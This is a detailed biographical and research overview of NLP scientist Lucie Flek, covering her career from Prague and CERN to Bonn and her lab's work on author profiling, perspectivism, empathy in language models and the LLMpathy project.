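# Lucie Flek: career and research in natural language processing

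## From Prague and CERN to a professorship in Bonn

Lucie Flek is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing. She is Professor of Data Science and Language Technologies at the University of Bonn, where she leads the Conversational AI and Social Analytics (CAISA) lab. She also chairs the language area of the Lamarr Institute, a German institute for machine learning and artificial intelligence. According to the institute's *Prof. Dr. Lucie Flek*, her research centres on the safety and robustness of language models, their alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend and value) and their use in scientific discovery.

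Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that uses computers to analyse and produce human language. Spam filters, machine translation and voice assistants all depend on it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. By repeating this step, it can write passages and answer questions, as the model behind ChatGPT does. Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a particular use, such as answering a bank's customers. Flek started her doctorate in NLP in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, after working with particle physics data and in online shopping.

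### Prague, Oulu and CERN

Flek earned her doctorate under the name Lucie Flekova. Her thesis, *Leveraging Lexical-Semantic Knowledge for Text Classification Tasks* (Flekova, 2017), is the best source for the dates of her early career because it includes an academic CV, as the doctoral regulations of the Technical University of Darmstadt required. The CV lists only degrees and research posts, so the dates of her industry jobs have to come from other sources.

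She enrolled in computer science at the Czech Technical University in Prague in September 2005. In the same month she began a second course at the city's University of Economics, which she finished eight years later. From August 2007 to May 2008 she studied business informatics in Oulu, Finland. Her 2009 bachelor's thesis, an interactive program for learning microeconomics, combined computer science and economics.

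She worked twice at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. She was a summer student there from June to August 2009, then a technical fellow from October 2010 to June 2011, during the last nine months of her master's course in computer science. Her master's thesis, *Big data processing optimization in high energy physics*, dealt with efficiently processing the large volumes of data that particle experiments produce.

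Later accounts of Flek's work at CERN differ slightly. *Empathy and sarcasm*, a portrait published by the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI), places her at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator. It also says she studied computer science at Prague's Faculty of Nuclear Physics, while her own CV names only the university. An earlier version of the Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Lucie Flek* mentions searches for axions, hypothetical light particles that some physicists suggest make up dark matter. Underline's speaker biography, *Lucie Flek*, describes the CERN job only as data science. She was at CERN twice, so these descriptions of her work there could all be accurate. The thesis title is the firmest evidence, and it suggests that her own part was data processing.

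### Google, then a doctorate in Darmstadt

Flek's CV has a gap between June 2011, when she left CERN, and October 2012, when she started in Darmstadt. She probably worked at Google during this time. According to *Empathy and sarcasm*, her skill with large datasets took her from CERN to Google, where she turned to the machine understanding of language, and she then returned to university for her doctorate. That order leaves at most sixteen months for the job, though no source gives its exact dates. The Lamarr Institute credits her with contributing to the European launch of Google Shopping Search, a service for finding products across online shops.

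That work may have influenced the topic of her second master's thesis, on legal aspects of international e-commerce in web search. She completed her economics degree with this thesis in September 2013, a year into her Darmstadt post. The title page of her doctoral thesis has "Ing. et Ing." before her name, one Czech engineer's title for each master's degree.

Flek told hessian.AI that language is "even more fun" than physics because it depends on how people behave, and people are often irrational and do not follow rules the way physical objects do. She added that understanding a sentence requires some knowledge of human behaviour and of the social setting in which it is used.

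From October 2012 to December 2016 she was a research associate at the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab, Iryna Gurevych's NLP group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In her thesis acknowledgements, Flekova thanks Gurevych for the chance to enter the field. Several public and charitable sources funded her work, among them the Volkswagen Foundation, the German Research Foundation and Software Campus, a programme of the federal research ministry that also gave her a mentor from industry. In the thesis she examines whether expert-made dictionaries of word meanings still help programs that sort texts into categories.

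From June to September 2015 she was a visiting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Positive Psychology Center, supervised by Lyle Ungar. In January 2017 she began a research visit to the computer science department of University College London as a mobility fellow, supervised by Ingemar Cox. At both universities she worked on user modelling for psychology and the social sciences. User modelling means representing a person's characteristics, such as traits or habits, based on what they write or do.

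Flek earned her doctorate in 2017. The title page of her thesis, which the university approved as part of the degree, gives a submission date of 28 February 2017 and a defence date of 24 April 2017. *Empathy and sarcasm* gives the year as 2016, possibly through confusion with the end of her Darmstadt employment in December 2016. She was already in London when she submitted the thesis. Gurevych, Benno Stein of the Bauhaus University in Weimar and Walter Daelemans of the University of Antwerp reviewed it.

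### Amazon Alexa and the return to university

Flek then returned to industry, spending three years as a research program manager in the AI division of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to the Lamarr Institute's earlier profile, she managed research programs in natural language understanding, the part of an assistant that turns a spoken request into something the software can act on. In its current profile, the institute emphasizes multilingual scaling, which means extending the system across languages.

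The evidence dates Flek's time at Amazon only to roughly 2017 to 2020. Her CV of February 2017 ends with the London fellowship. She was a professor by 2 July 2020, judging by the title she is given in CAISA Lab's *BMBF funds Lucie Flek to establish an AI research group* (2020). A little over three years passed between her defence and that notice, so she could have spent a full three years at Amazon only if she started within about two months of the defence.

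According to *Empathy and sarcasm*, Flek gave up her jobs at Google and Amazon to pursue "why questions" in academia. Technology companies offer interesting data and plenty of computing power but, in her experience, little time for details or deep questions. The drawback of the move, she said, was that universities struggle to match the infrastructure of the American companies, as do Germany and Europe as a whole. The companies' models were growing almost monthly, while the companies disclosed less and less about how they trained them. She saw this as a reason for academic research, because somebody has to challenge the large industrial systems and find out where they are useful and where the risks lie. These are the only reasons on record, and she gave them in retrospect, in a portrait by an organisation that supported her work and could offer researchers computing resources.

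### Mainz and Marburg

Her first professorship was in artificial intelligence, in Mainz. Her entry on Loop, the researcher directory of the publisher Frontiers, lists her as an associate professor at the University of Applied Sciences there. German universities of applied sciences concentrate on teaching and practical work, and a new professor at one does not normally arrive with a research group.

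In July 2020, the CAISA Lab announced that Flek had received a grant of more than one million euros from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research to lead an independent group for four years. The project, DynSoDA, started from her objection that NLP models typically treat a text as if it meant the same to everyone. b-it's *Dynamically Social Natural Language Processing for Online Discourse Analysis (DynSoDA)* dates the project from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2024 and places it in a funding line for women early in their AI research careers. The grant therefore continued after she left Mainz and after she moved from Marburg to Bonn.

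In 2021 she moved to the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science at the Philipps University of Marburg. Her group there was officially called "Language Technologies", but it is the same group as the CAISA lab, and the university's *Language Technologies* page directs visitors to the lab's website.

Marburg is in the state of Hesse, and hessian.AI supported the lab. It paid directly for one of Flek's postdoctoral researchers and helped her build a research network and make contact with industry. According to CAISA Lab's *News*, it also supported a summer school that the lab ran from 28 August to 3 September 2022 for schoolgirls with a passion for mathematics or computer science. The lab's women researchers designed and taught the classes.

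### The chair in Bonn

Flek holds a W3 professorship, the highest grade on the German professorial scale, at the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology (b-it), a joint centre of the universities in those two cities. The b-it welcome notice gives her starting date as 1 April but no year.

Flek almost certainly moved to Bonn in April 2023. In CAISA Lab's *CAISA Highlights 2023!* (2024), where members look back on the year, doctoral researcher Shaina Ashraf writes of relocating to Bonn with the lab, and Charlie Welch, who led a junior research group, also recalls moving there. An earlier April is unlikely because b-it's welcome notice already calls Flek a principal investigator at the Lamarr Institute, which opened only in September 2022.

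The University of Bonn's official yearbook, *Chronik des Akademischen Jahres 2022/2023* (2023), lists five new W3 professors in the Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences, including one appointed on 1 April 2023, but not Flek. In Germany a call to a chair and the formal appointment are separate steps, so she may have started work before her appointment was completed, or the editors may have missed her. The lab members' accounts are better evidence of when she arrived than her absence from the list.

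She initially kept her ties with Marburg. According to the welcome notice, she was conducting research at both universities, and the CAISA Lab describes itself on its home page as based mainly at b-it and the Marburg department. The chair, originally called "Data Science and Engineering", is now called "Data Science and Language Technologies".

Flek's group belongs to Department VII of Bonn's Institute of Computer Science. The University of Bonn's *Language Technologies* describes the department as having two groups, hers and Rafet Sifa's Applied Machine Learning Lab. Sifa's group concentrates on applying machine learning, for instance in text analysis and medical informatics. Hers works on personalisation (adapting a system's answers to who is speaking or being addressed), on supplying models with outside knowledge, and on making language systems robust and fair.

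### The Lamarr Institute and the physics projects

Flek also works at the Lamarr Institute, in which the University of Bonn is a partner. The institute develops large multilingual language models and is one of five university AI centres in Germany that have had permanent funding since the summer of 2022 under the federal government's AI strategy. Flek joined as a principal investigator and is now Area Chair for NLP. In *Celebrating Our Achievements in 2024* (2024), CAISA Lab reports a joint paper on multilingual alignment with teams at Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute for data analysis. The lab wrote another paper with the Technical University of Dortmund on pruning, which means removing parts of a language model so that it needs less computing power to run.

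From 12 to 19 April 2024, Flek travelled along the American West Coast with a delegation led by Hendrik Wüst, the head of government of North Rhine-Westphalia, Bonn's home state. According to b-it's *News*, she spoke for the university and the Lamarr Institute at a symposium on transatlantic cooperation in AI.

Her remaining memberships connect her with the natural sciences again. The Lamarr Institute's notice about her European research grant, *ERC Starting Grant for Lamarr-Chair Lucie Flek*, lists her as a member of two of the University of Bonn's transdisciplinary research areas, "Modelling" and "Matter", and of the Excellence Cluster "Our Dynamic Universe", a large research consortium running since January 2026.

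The CAISA Lab argues that a language model is essentially a tool for finding complex patterns in long sequences, which need not consist of words. One project applies the models to light curves, which record the brightness of a galaxy's active core night after night. Others concern the search for high-frequency gravitational waves and for new clusters of galaxies. A project on AI safety tests how easily small disturbances in the input can mislead the models that particle physicists use, and its researchers also want to estimate how much uncertainty those models add to a measurement. With seed money from "Modelling", the lab uses language models to extract findings from published experiments and reconstruct the networks by which genes regulate one another, looking for the faults associated with cancer. At the end of 2024 most of this work was new, and the lab described what the physics projects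 might reveal but had no results to report yet.

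## Inferring an author's traits from text

User modelling, the work that took Flek to Philadelphia and London, shares most of its methods with sorting documents by topic. Anyone can check a document's topic, such as whether an article is about football, by reading it. Checking a guess about the writer's age requires a birth date, and checking a personality trait usually requires a questionnaire. User modelling also draws on features that a topic classifier can mostly ignore, such as words like "I" and "the". Pronouns, sentence length and spelling can reveal a good deal about a writer.

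Until 2017 Flek published on these questions under the name Lucie Flekova, mainly with her supervisors Gurevych and Ungar and with Daniel Preoţiuc-Pietro, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Cox, her supervisor in London, had worked on the related problem of inferring the socioeconomic status of social media users.

### Supersenses

In her thesis, Flekova set out to show that expert-made dictionaries can be useful in practical language processing. Many researchers at the time thought them too academic, because a program could learn what words mean from the texts themselves. She started from the "bag of words", a standard method in which a classifier learns from labelled documents which words go with which label, ignoring word order.

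She identified three problems with it. The first is ambiguity, since "bank" has several meanings and a short text may not contain a word such as "river" or "finance" to clarify which is meant. The second is synonymy, since a classifier trained on examples of "bought" but not "acquired" has no information about "acquired". The third is the number of word combinations, since the training data needed to learn which combinations matter grows exponentially with the number of words.

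She addressed this by adding information from a lexical-semantic resource, a database of word meanings and the relations between them. The best known is Princeton University's WordNet, which groups 206,941 pairs of a word and a sense into 117,659 sets of synonyms and arranges many of these in a hierarchy, with "bike" below "vehicle". WordNet's editors also sorted its nouns into 26 broad categories, such as animal, food and person, and its verbs into 15, such as motion and communication. Researchers later named these categories supersenses.

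Flekova illustrates the use of broad word classes with a classifier meant to detect pets that need attention. The classifier is trained on a sentence about a cat miaowing in the bathroom and then given one about a dog howling in the living room. The important words in the two sentences are all different, but once each word is also labelled with its class, both sentences contain an animal, a location and an animal sound. A sentence about Anthony singing at the disco contains a person and a performance instead.

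A program has to resolve a word's ambiguity before it can attach the right class. Flekova tried the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the word's surroundings. In "pine cone", for example, the definitions of the tree and of its fruit both contain "evergreen" and "trees". When she replaced words with senses in her classifiers, the results were inconclusive. She also checked 100 words by hand in each of five collections of text. A simplified Lesk algorithm chose the correct sense for 56 to 67 percent of them, while always choosing the most common sense was correct for 68 to 81 percent.

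One problem is that WordNet's distinctions are finer than most tasks need. It lists eight senses of "duck", including a score of zero in cricket and lowering one's head. In Flekova's example, the program only has to decide whether the duck is an animal or a food. Choosing among eight senses gives it more chances to make mistakes, and many of the distinctions don't affect the final label. She therefore trained a model to assign supersenses directly. On two sets of Twitter posts, it performed about as well as the best earlier systems.

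To handle word combinations, she used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. An ordinary embedding gives "duck" one position, dominated by its most frequent sense. Flekova and Gurevych made two altered copies of 500,000 sense-labelled Wikipedia articles. One replaced the labelled words with their supersenses, such as animal or food, and the other attached the supersense to the word. They trained on all three versions together to place words, supersenses and combinations of the two in a single space, where duck the animal and duck the food can have separate positions. In several tasks, neural networks using these embeddings classified texts better than networks using word embeddings alone.

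### Extraverts, real and fictional

In her thesis, Flekova tested supersenses most fully on extraversion, the tendency to be sociable and assertive. She used three existing collections: 2,479 essays in which psychology students wrote down whatever came to mind, 9,917 Facebook posts by 250 users, and transcripts of videos by 404 YouTubers. The students and Facebook users had filled in personality questionnaires. Crowdworkers judged each YouTuber's personality after watching a minute of video.

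Her classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. She trained it on nine tenths of each collection, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until she had tested it on every tenth. The table gives the percentage of people it correctly labelled as extravert or introvert.

| Information given to the classifier | Essays | Facebook | YouTube |
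|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 54.6 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| Words and psychological word lists | 55.7 | 57.9 | 62.3 |
| Words and supersenses, found through Lesk | 61.9 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Words and supersenses, assigned directly | 64.9 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| No text: always choose the larger group | 51.7 | 61.6 | 59.7 |

On YouTube, one of the two supersense versions only tied with plain words, so Flekova's claim that supersenses beat words in all cases is slightly too strong. Both versions also did worse there than always choosing the larger group. She attributes the YouTube result to fillers such as "um", which help to reveal extraverts but which supersenses leave out because they cover only nouns and verbs. On Facebook, the better version beat always choosing the larger group by half a percentage point. The one clear success was on the essays, where accuracy rose by ten points, but the F-score,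 which combines how many of a group a classifier finds with how often it is right, rose by only four.

She and Gurevych then tried the same task on characters in novels. Characters cannot fill in questionnaires, so the researchers used votes from a website where readers classify them. Tyrion Lannister of *A Game of Thrones* had 52 votes for extravert and one for introvert, while Harry Potter had one for extravert and 71 for introvert. The researchers extracted 21,857 utterances by 175 characters from the e-books. Predictions based on words alone were 51.4 percent accurate, while always choosing the larger group would have been 54.3 percent accurate. WordNet's supersenses gave 54.8 percent, barely above that baseline. VerbNet's finer verb classes raised accuracy to 61.7 percent.

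A second system ignored speech and used 22,030 actions, such as "unrolled the paper". With every type of clue included, it reached 62.3 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for always choosing the larger group. Extraverts in fiction jump, fight and shout, while introverts hope, wish and sleep. Combining speech and action gave 76 percent, but for only 115 characters. Flekova warns that some of the strongest clues were specific to particular books, such as Tolkien's, where elves tend to be introverts.

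The readers' votes had split the characters into two opposite groups, but when Flekova had fans answer a 60-item questionnaire about the same characters, most scores fell near the middle, as they do for real people. She suggests that readers who were unsure about a character did not vote. A classifier trained on the votes would learn that almost everyone is strongly one type or the other, only because of how the website asked its question.

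### Style, age and income

Supersenses describe what people write about, which is of limited use for inferring some traits. When Flekova guessed the gender of bloggers from 3,100 posts, supersenses found through Lesk raised accuracy only from 65.6 to 67.3 percent. Adding features such as grammar, sentence length and emotional vocabulary raised it to 74.3 percent.

In *Exploring Stylistic Variation with Age and Income on Twitter*, Flekova, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2016) studied writing style separately from topic. They used almost 10.8 million tweets by 5,191 users to study income and 574,095 tweets by 4,279 users to study age. They measured the length of words and tweets, the share of each part of speech, stylistic habits such as stretched spellings ("wooow"), and how hard the text was to read according to standard readability formulas. Then they trained regression models to predict each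 user's age or income.

Predictions from the combined readability formulas correlated with income at 0.38 and with age at 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. People who used pronouns and interjections more often tended to have lower incomes. The correlation between readability and income was still 0.35 after the researchers controlled for age, so older people earning more and writing more formally did not fully explain it. The researchers proposed using such findings to adapt a text's style to its readers without changing its subject.

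A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation between people, far too little to estimate any one person's pay. The researchers didn't know what users earned, so they took the job title from each profile and assigned the average British income for that job, wherever the user lived. The age they controlled for was also an estimate, produced by another model. The study is therefore better evidence that style varies with occupation than that style reveals income.

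### How people misjudge writers

Human readers can also guess a writer's traits, and researchers often use these guesses as training labels. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) measured how reliable such guesses are. Crowdworkers read 20 tweets by one person and guessed either the person's gender or age. Nine crowdworkers judged each of 2,607 users whose gender the researchers knew and 826 users who had given their year of birth.

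Individual guesses about gender were right 75.7 percent of the time, and the majority vote of nine people was right for 85.8 percent of users. A classifier trained on 11,196 other users reached 82.9 percent. Combining it with the human guesses gave 87.7 percent, so people and the classifier made partly different mistakes. Age was harder to guess, and the average of nine guesses was off by about six years, compared with 8.6 years for always guessing the average age. The guesses for older users were much too low.

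The researchers then examined which words led people to guess wrongly. Tweeting about teams and players had a correlation of 0.28 with being a man, but 0.37 with being taken for one. Business, politics and technology also misled people into guessing that the author was a man, while shopping, housework and feelings misled them into guessing a woman. Flekova and colleagues conclude that people mostly relied on accurate stereotypes but gave them too much weight. This conclusion fits the gender results better than the age results. People took golf and racing as signs that an author was older, although neither topic had a statistically significant link to age, and they associated anger with youth, which the data didn't support either.

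Such errors carry over into software. The team trained one classifier on the users' real gender and another on the crowd's majority guess, then tested both on new users. Training on the crowd's guesses lowered overall accuracy only from 85.3 to 83.4 percent, but it lowered the share of men correctly identified from 86 to 79 percent. The crowd had mistaken men for women more often than the reverse, and the classifier trained on its guesses did the same. The study was also limited by allowing only two answers for gender.

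In *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts*, Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues looked for the personal attributes that make someone good at inferring an author's traits from text. Flekova reports in her thesis that annotators were more accurate if they scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a psychological measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own view.

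### "Returning the N to NLP"

In *Returning the N to NLP*, Flek (2020) argued that the field had lost sight of the "natural" in its name. Her criticism, which also motivated the DynSoDA project, was that NLP tools treat a text as if it meant the same to everyone, although linguists have long known that meaning depends on who is speaking and who is listening. In practice, she wrote, this favours people who resemble those who wrote the training data. Search engines have long tailored results to the user, and nobody expects a search for "pizzeria" to return the same list in every city.

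Flek had some experimental support. In *Human Centered NLP with User-Factor Adaptation*, Lynn, Son and colleagues adapted classifiers to each writer's age, gender and personality in five language tasks, including sentiment analysis. Their method keeps every ordinary feature and adds a copy multiplied by the writer's score on a trait. A word can then count differently for a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, while the original feature preserves what the two have in common. Flek notes that researchers tend to report personalisation only when it works, so nobody has mapped the tasks where it fails.

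Flek described personalisation in stages. Users might first tell a system about themselves. More conveniently, the system could infer their traits from what they write. Eventually it would keep several profiles of each person, because people write differently to friends and to colleagues. She compared this with newer word embeddings, which represent a word differently in each context, and proposed "senses" of a user's identity in the same way. The paper is a survey and a proposal, and includes no experiment testing whether such profiles would work.

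She also wanted to change how researchers test their systems. Researchers usually treat the majority vote of anonymous annotators as the truth, even when the annotators disagree. For sarcasm, Flek separated the question of whether the author intended it from the question of whether readers perceived it. Only the author can answer the first question. For the second, she wanted researchers to specify a group of readers and score a system against that group's judgements. This is close to what researchers now call perspectivism, the practice of keeping annotators' disagreements as data.

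When arguing for automatic profiling, Flek wrote that human judges do surprisingly badly at it, but her own results are more mixed. In an early test on blogs, 20 annotators guessed gender with 55 percent accuracy. In the 2016 study, single guessers also did worse than the classifier, but the vote of nine people did better.

She took the ethical objections seriously. Profiling can harm people even when a stereotype is accurate on average, because it may be wrong about the individual. Keeping several profiles per person was partly meant to reduce this harm, but it requires a longer record of each person's writing, which reduces privacy. Her safeguards were consent, openness about the use of personalisation, and research inside companies' own apps, so that academics would not have to collect personal data separately. She thought it almost impossible to prevent the abuse of a technology after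 its release and preferred to warn the public early.

Language models have since changed both the methods and the risk. A current model infers the meaning of "duck" from the rest of the sentence without WordNet, and few researchers would now build a classifier from hand-chosen features. It can also predict a stranger's age or occupation from a few pasted posts, without labelled examples or special training. In 2016, this took a research team and thousands of users with known traits. Flek aimed her safeguards at the institutions that collect such data, and they do little to restrain a private person using a chatbot.

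## The CAISA lab and systems that adapt to the person

In Darmstadt and Philadelphia, Flek usually tried to predict a writer's traits, such as age or personality type. At the CAISA lab, researchers instead give a language system information about a person so that it can work out what a sentence means to them or adapt its answers to them.

### Founding and name

The lab's website gives no founding date, but its oldest news item is a federal grant from July 2020 that paid for a new research group on the DynSoDA project. TU Darmstadt's job advert *Doctoral Researcher*, for a post starting that October, describes the group as "newly forming". The group therefore took shape in 2020, before Flek moved to Marburg. It was using the name CAISA Lab by January 2021, and it calls Joan Plepi, who completed his doctorate in July 2024, its first member.

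The lab kept the name CAISA when it moved from Marburg to Bonn in 2023, but its official name changed from "Language Technologies" to "Data Science and Language Technologies". The CAISA lab and the official group are essentially the same, and the group's entry in ErUM-Data-Hub's German directory for data-heavy physics, *Data Science & Language Technologies Group*, gives the CAISA page as its homepage. Both names remain in use. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Kluge Corrêa, Flek and colleagues, 2026), a paper on open language models for Portuguese, lists Nicholas Kluge Corrêa at the CAISA lab and Flek as the leader of the Data Science and Language Technologies group.

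### Four areas of work

One of the four areas of interest CAISA Lab lists is how to represent users, including what a system needs to know about a person and how to protect their privacy. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2024) studied differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any individual. The technique widened performance gaps between groups of people under ordinary training, but narrowed them under a training method designed to protect the worst-served group.

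Another area is conversation about opinions. A language model has never used a product, so it has no experience to base an opinion on. Vahid Sadiri Javadi, Martin Potthast and Flek addressed this in *OpinionConv* (2023) by taking opinions from customer reviews and using them in simulated sales conversations. Participants in their user studies found the opinions realistic.

The lab also studies how opinions change and how misinformation spreads. In a 2022 CAISA Lab interview, Flora Sakketou, a postdoctoral researcher in deep learning for NLP, describes projects to identify users likely to spread fake news and to follow a user's posts over time for signs of radicalisation. She also worked with Henri-Jacques Geiss and Flek on *OK Boomer* (2022), a study of over two million Reddit posts by more than 20,000 users. The degree of separation between discussion communities depended more on differences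 in age and other social characteristics than on differences in opinion. However, the team had estimated those characteristics from the users' writing, and warned that topic strongly influenced the classifiers. Flekova had found in 2016 that topic also influenced people's guesses about such characteristics.

The fourth area is learning from little data. In *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (2022), Allison Lahnala, Charlie Welch, Béla Neuendorf and Flek fine-tuned a language model to produce less toxic text, using between 7,500 and 30,000 examples chosen for their empathy. They got better results than earlier researchers had with 2.3 million examples. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact language model for Hindi, which Shiza Fatimah built for her master's thesis.

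### Predicting each person's verdict

In *Returning the N to NLP*, Flek asked researchers to stop treating the majority vote as the truth. Plepi, Neuendorf, Flek and Welch put this into practice with thousands of judges in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022). The paper combines perspectivism, which keeps the judges' disagreements as data, with personalisation. Earlier personalised systems had mostly interpreted text that a person had already written, but Plepi and colleagues used the same methods to predict the judgement a person would give.

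Their data came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply with a verdict. The researchers kept only users who had given more than five verdicts, which left about 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people. About 150,000 of these cleared the person who asked.

The model estimates *p(v | a, p, T)*, the probability that judge *a* will give verdict *v* on post *p*, given *T*, the comments that the judge wrote on other posts. It reads only the title of the post. The team compared five ways of telling it about the judge:

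- an average of the judge's other comments, after turning each comment into a list of numbers;
- a network linking judges who had commented on the same posts;
- a profile of which other judges the person writes like, according to a program trained to recognise authors;
- a random sample of the judge's comments, placed in front of the title;
- an ID only.

They tested each version on a random selection of verdicts, then on judges who were not in the training data, and finally on situations that were not in it. The table shows the percentage of verdicts predicted correctly.

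| Information about the judge | Random selection | New judges | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of comments | 86.1 | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Network of judges | 86.0 | 85.6 | 67.8 |
| Writing profile | 85.5 | 85.2 | 68.4 |
| ID only | 85.1 | 84.3 | 66.7 |
| Sample of comments | 83.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| None: always choose the more common verdict | 70 | 70 | 71 |

Most of the 86 percent accuracy probably comes from something other than personalisation. The ID-only version was still right for 84.3 percent of new judges' verdicts, even though an ID absent from its training data carried no information about the judge. That data included other people's verdicts on the same posts, so the model could learn what the forum thought of them. Adding the new judges' comments raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Plepi and colleagues likewise concluded that exposure to particular situations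 helped the model more than exposure to particular people.

On new situations, every version was less accurate than always choosing the more common verdict. That comparison is a little harsh because the researchers had trained the models to give weight to the rarer verdict too. The models scored 53 to 56 on macro F1, which counts both verdicts equally. The paper gives the baseline as 50, but always choosing the more common verdict would score only about 42. The models had learned something about new conflicts, but not enough to predict an individual's verdict reliably.

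A second experiment tests personalisation more cleanly because it includes a model with no information about the judge. Here the models also received the judge's comment, with the words stating the verdict removed, and had to predict the verdict from it. On new situations, the model given only the text scored 83.0 percent and the best personalised version scored 84.2 percent.

Predictions were better for conflicts within families than between strangers or colleagues. Plepi and colleagues took this to mean that personalisation helps more when the people in conflict are close. However, they did not include an unpersonalised model in this comparison, so family conflicts may simply be easier to predict.

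The lab's later paper *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024), by Olufunke Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, compared ways of representing judges on seven datasets. A simple token for each user consistently beat more complex models. Plepi, Welch and Flek moved from predicting verdicts to generating them. For *Perspective Taking through Generating Responses to Conflict Situations* (2024), they collected 20 to 500 statements that each of 6,000 Reddit users had made about themselves. Their best model used the statements most relevant to the conflict to generate the response the user might give.

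Predicting individual views well would not settle how to use the predictions. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a critique from outside the lab, personalisation changes the problem of disagreement without necessarily solving it. Personalisation can usefully match a scientific explanation to a student's level, but it can also reinforce a user's false beliefs, so somebody has to decide when it is appropriate. Plepi and colleagues had earlier warned that others could use their methods to profile people's views of social norms. They wanted users to know about such inferences and to be able to opt out of automated decisions based on them.

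### Two kinds of empathy

The lab's work on empathy distinguishes emotional from cognitive empathy, a distinction that *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) took from psychology. Emotional empathy is an automatic reaction to another person's state, such as sharing their pain or feeling sympathy. Cognitive empathy is the deliberate effort to work out what the other person thinks and feels, for instance by imagining the situation from their side.

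One of their examples is a counselling session with a patient who has had a heart attack. He says his test results were good but he gets scared when he feels pain. The counsellor replies that the pain reminds him of his heart attack. She has to understand why he is scared in order to say this, but she doesn't have to feel scared herself.

Lahnala, Welch, Flek and David Jurgens of the University of Michigan examined how 48 NLP papers on empathy described and measured it. Eight gave no description, ten left readers to infer one, and ten were vague or confused empathy with something else. Nineteen used a single rating that covered only emotional empathy, while eight rated emotional and cognitive aspects separately. The team concluded that researchers could not be sure they were studying the same thing, and that focusing on emotion had narrowed the field to simple tasks such as matching the user's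 mood. The review drew mainly on one archive of NLP papers, so it may not describe research published elsewhere.

They also recommended that researchers help people who need to show empathy in their work, for example by simulating patients for trainees to practise on, rather than build more chatbots that express it. Lahnala, Neuendorf and colleagues followed this up in *Appraisal Framework for Clinical Empathy* (2024). With Tina Stibane and a large medical school, they annotated simulated German conversations in which a doctor breaks bad news, as a basis for software that could give medical students feedback.

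### An early test in healthcare

The lab also tested what happens when a chatbot is trained to sound empathetic. *Challenges of GPT-3-based Conversational Agents for Healthcare* (2023), by Lechner, Lahnala and colleagues including Welch and Flek, used Curie, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The team fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, then trained it further on about 3,000 highly empathetic replies from mental health discussions on Reddit.

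Eight volunteers from the lab rated answers from the models and from real doctors without knowing which was which. In a separate test, annotators rated the models' answers to seven difficult questions on subjects including a gunshot wound, suicidal thoughts and a teenage pregnancy. The last column averages the unsafe ratings over those questions.

| Source of the answers | Correctness (0 to 1) | Empathy (−1 to 1) | Unsafe (0 to 1) |
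|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| With medical training | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| With medical and empathy training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Doctors | 0.91 | 0.35 | not tested |

The model with empathy training seemed almost as empathetic as the doctors and had the highest share of correct answers to ordinary questions. On the difficult questions it was the least safe of the three overall, although all its answers about the gunshot wound were judged safe. One answer in the study told the pregnant girl that she could have an abortion after giving birth. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the models were unsuitable for use with patients.

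The test was small, with three answers per model to each question, and "correct" meant only that an answer sounded reasonable to the volunteers. Current models are several generations newer, so the scores are now of historical interest. The test still shows that an answer can sound caring and be dangerous, and raters who judged only empathy would miss the danger.

### LLMpathy

The European Research Council awarded Flek a five-year, €1.5 million Starting Grant for LLMpathy, her largest project on these questions. In the University of Bonn's *ERC Starting Grant for Prof. Dr. Lucie Flek* (2025), she said that current systems can imitate empathy without really understanding the person they are talking to.

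She plans to give a language model a statistical profile of a person that links traits, values, emotions and actions. The traits might include impulsivity or trust. The data would come from psychological studies that follow people over time, partly through games. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, she wants to learn which parts of a person's profile and situation most influence a conversation. She considers existing tests of language models' social intelligence unsystematic.

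The model should then reason about people in steps. Flek told the Lamarr Institute that language models had learned to solve complex mathematical problems by breaking them down, and that she wanted them to treat human thinking and emotions in the same way. A system might start with what a person values, infer how an event probably affected them, and then choose a reply. It could also explain which information about the person had led to its advice. A plausible account of someone's feelings may still be wrong, and it is harder to check than a mathematical answer. The plan therefore depends on the psychological studies, which give the researchers people's own responses to compare with the model's.

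Flek also wants to place agents with different profiles in simulated conflicts and negotiations. The researchers would measure how well the agents take another's perspective, pursue their goals and resist manipulation.

The same profile could help a system manipulate its user. If it records that someone is impulsive, an assistant could suggest waiting a day before a large purchase, but a shop could use the same information to tell them that an offer ends in ten minutes. Lahnala and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that understanding people's emotions can help someone abuse them as well as care for them. LLMpathy is supposed to study manipulation too, including emotional pressure to buy and misinformation tailored to a person's fears. Flek argues that protecting people from it requires understanding how personalisation works. That is a reasonable case for the research, but the project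 also plans to release its tools as open source, so manipulators could use them too.

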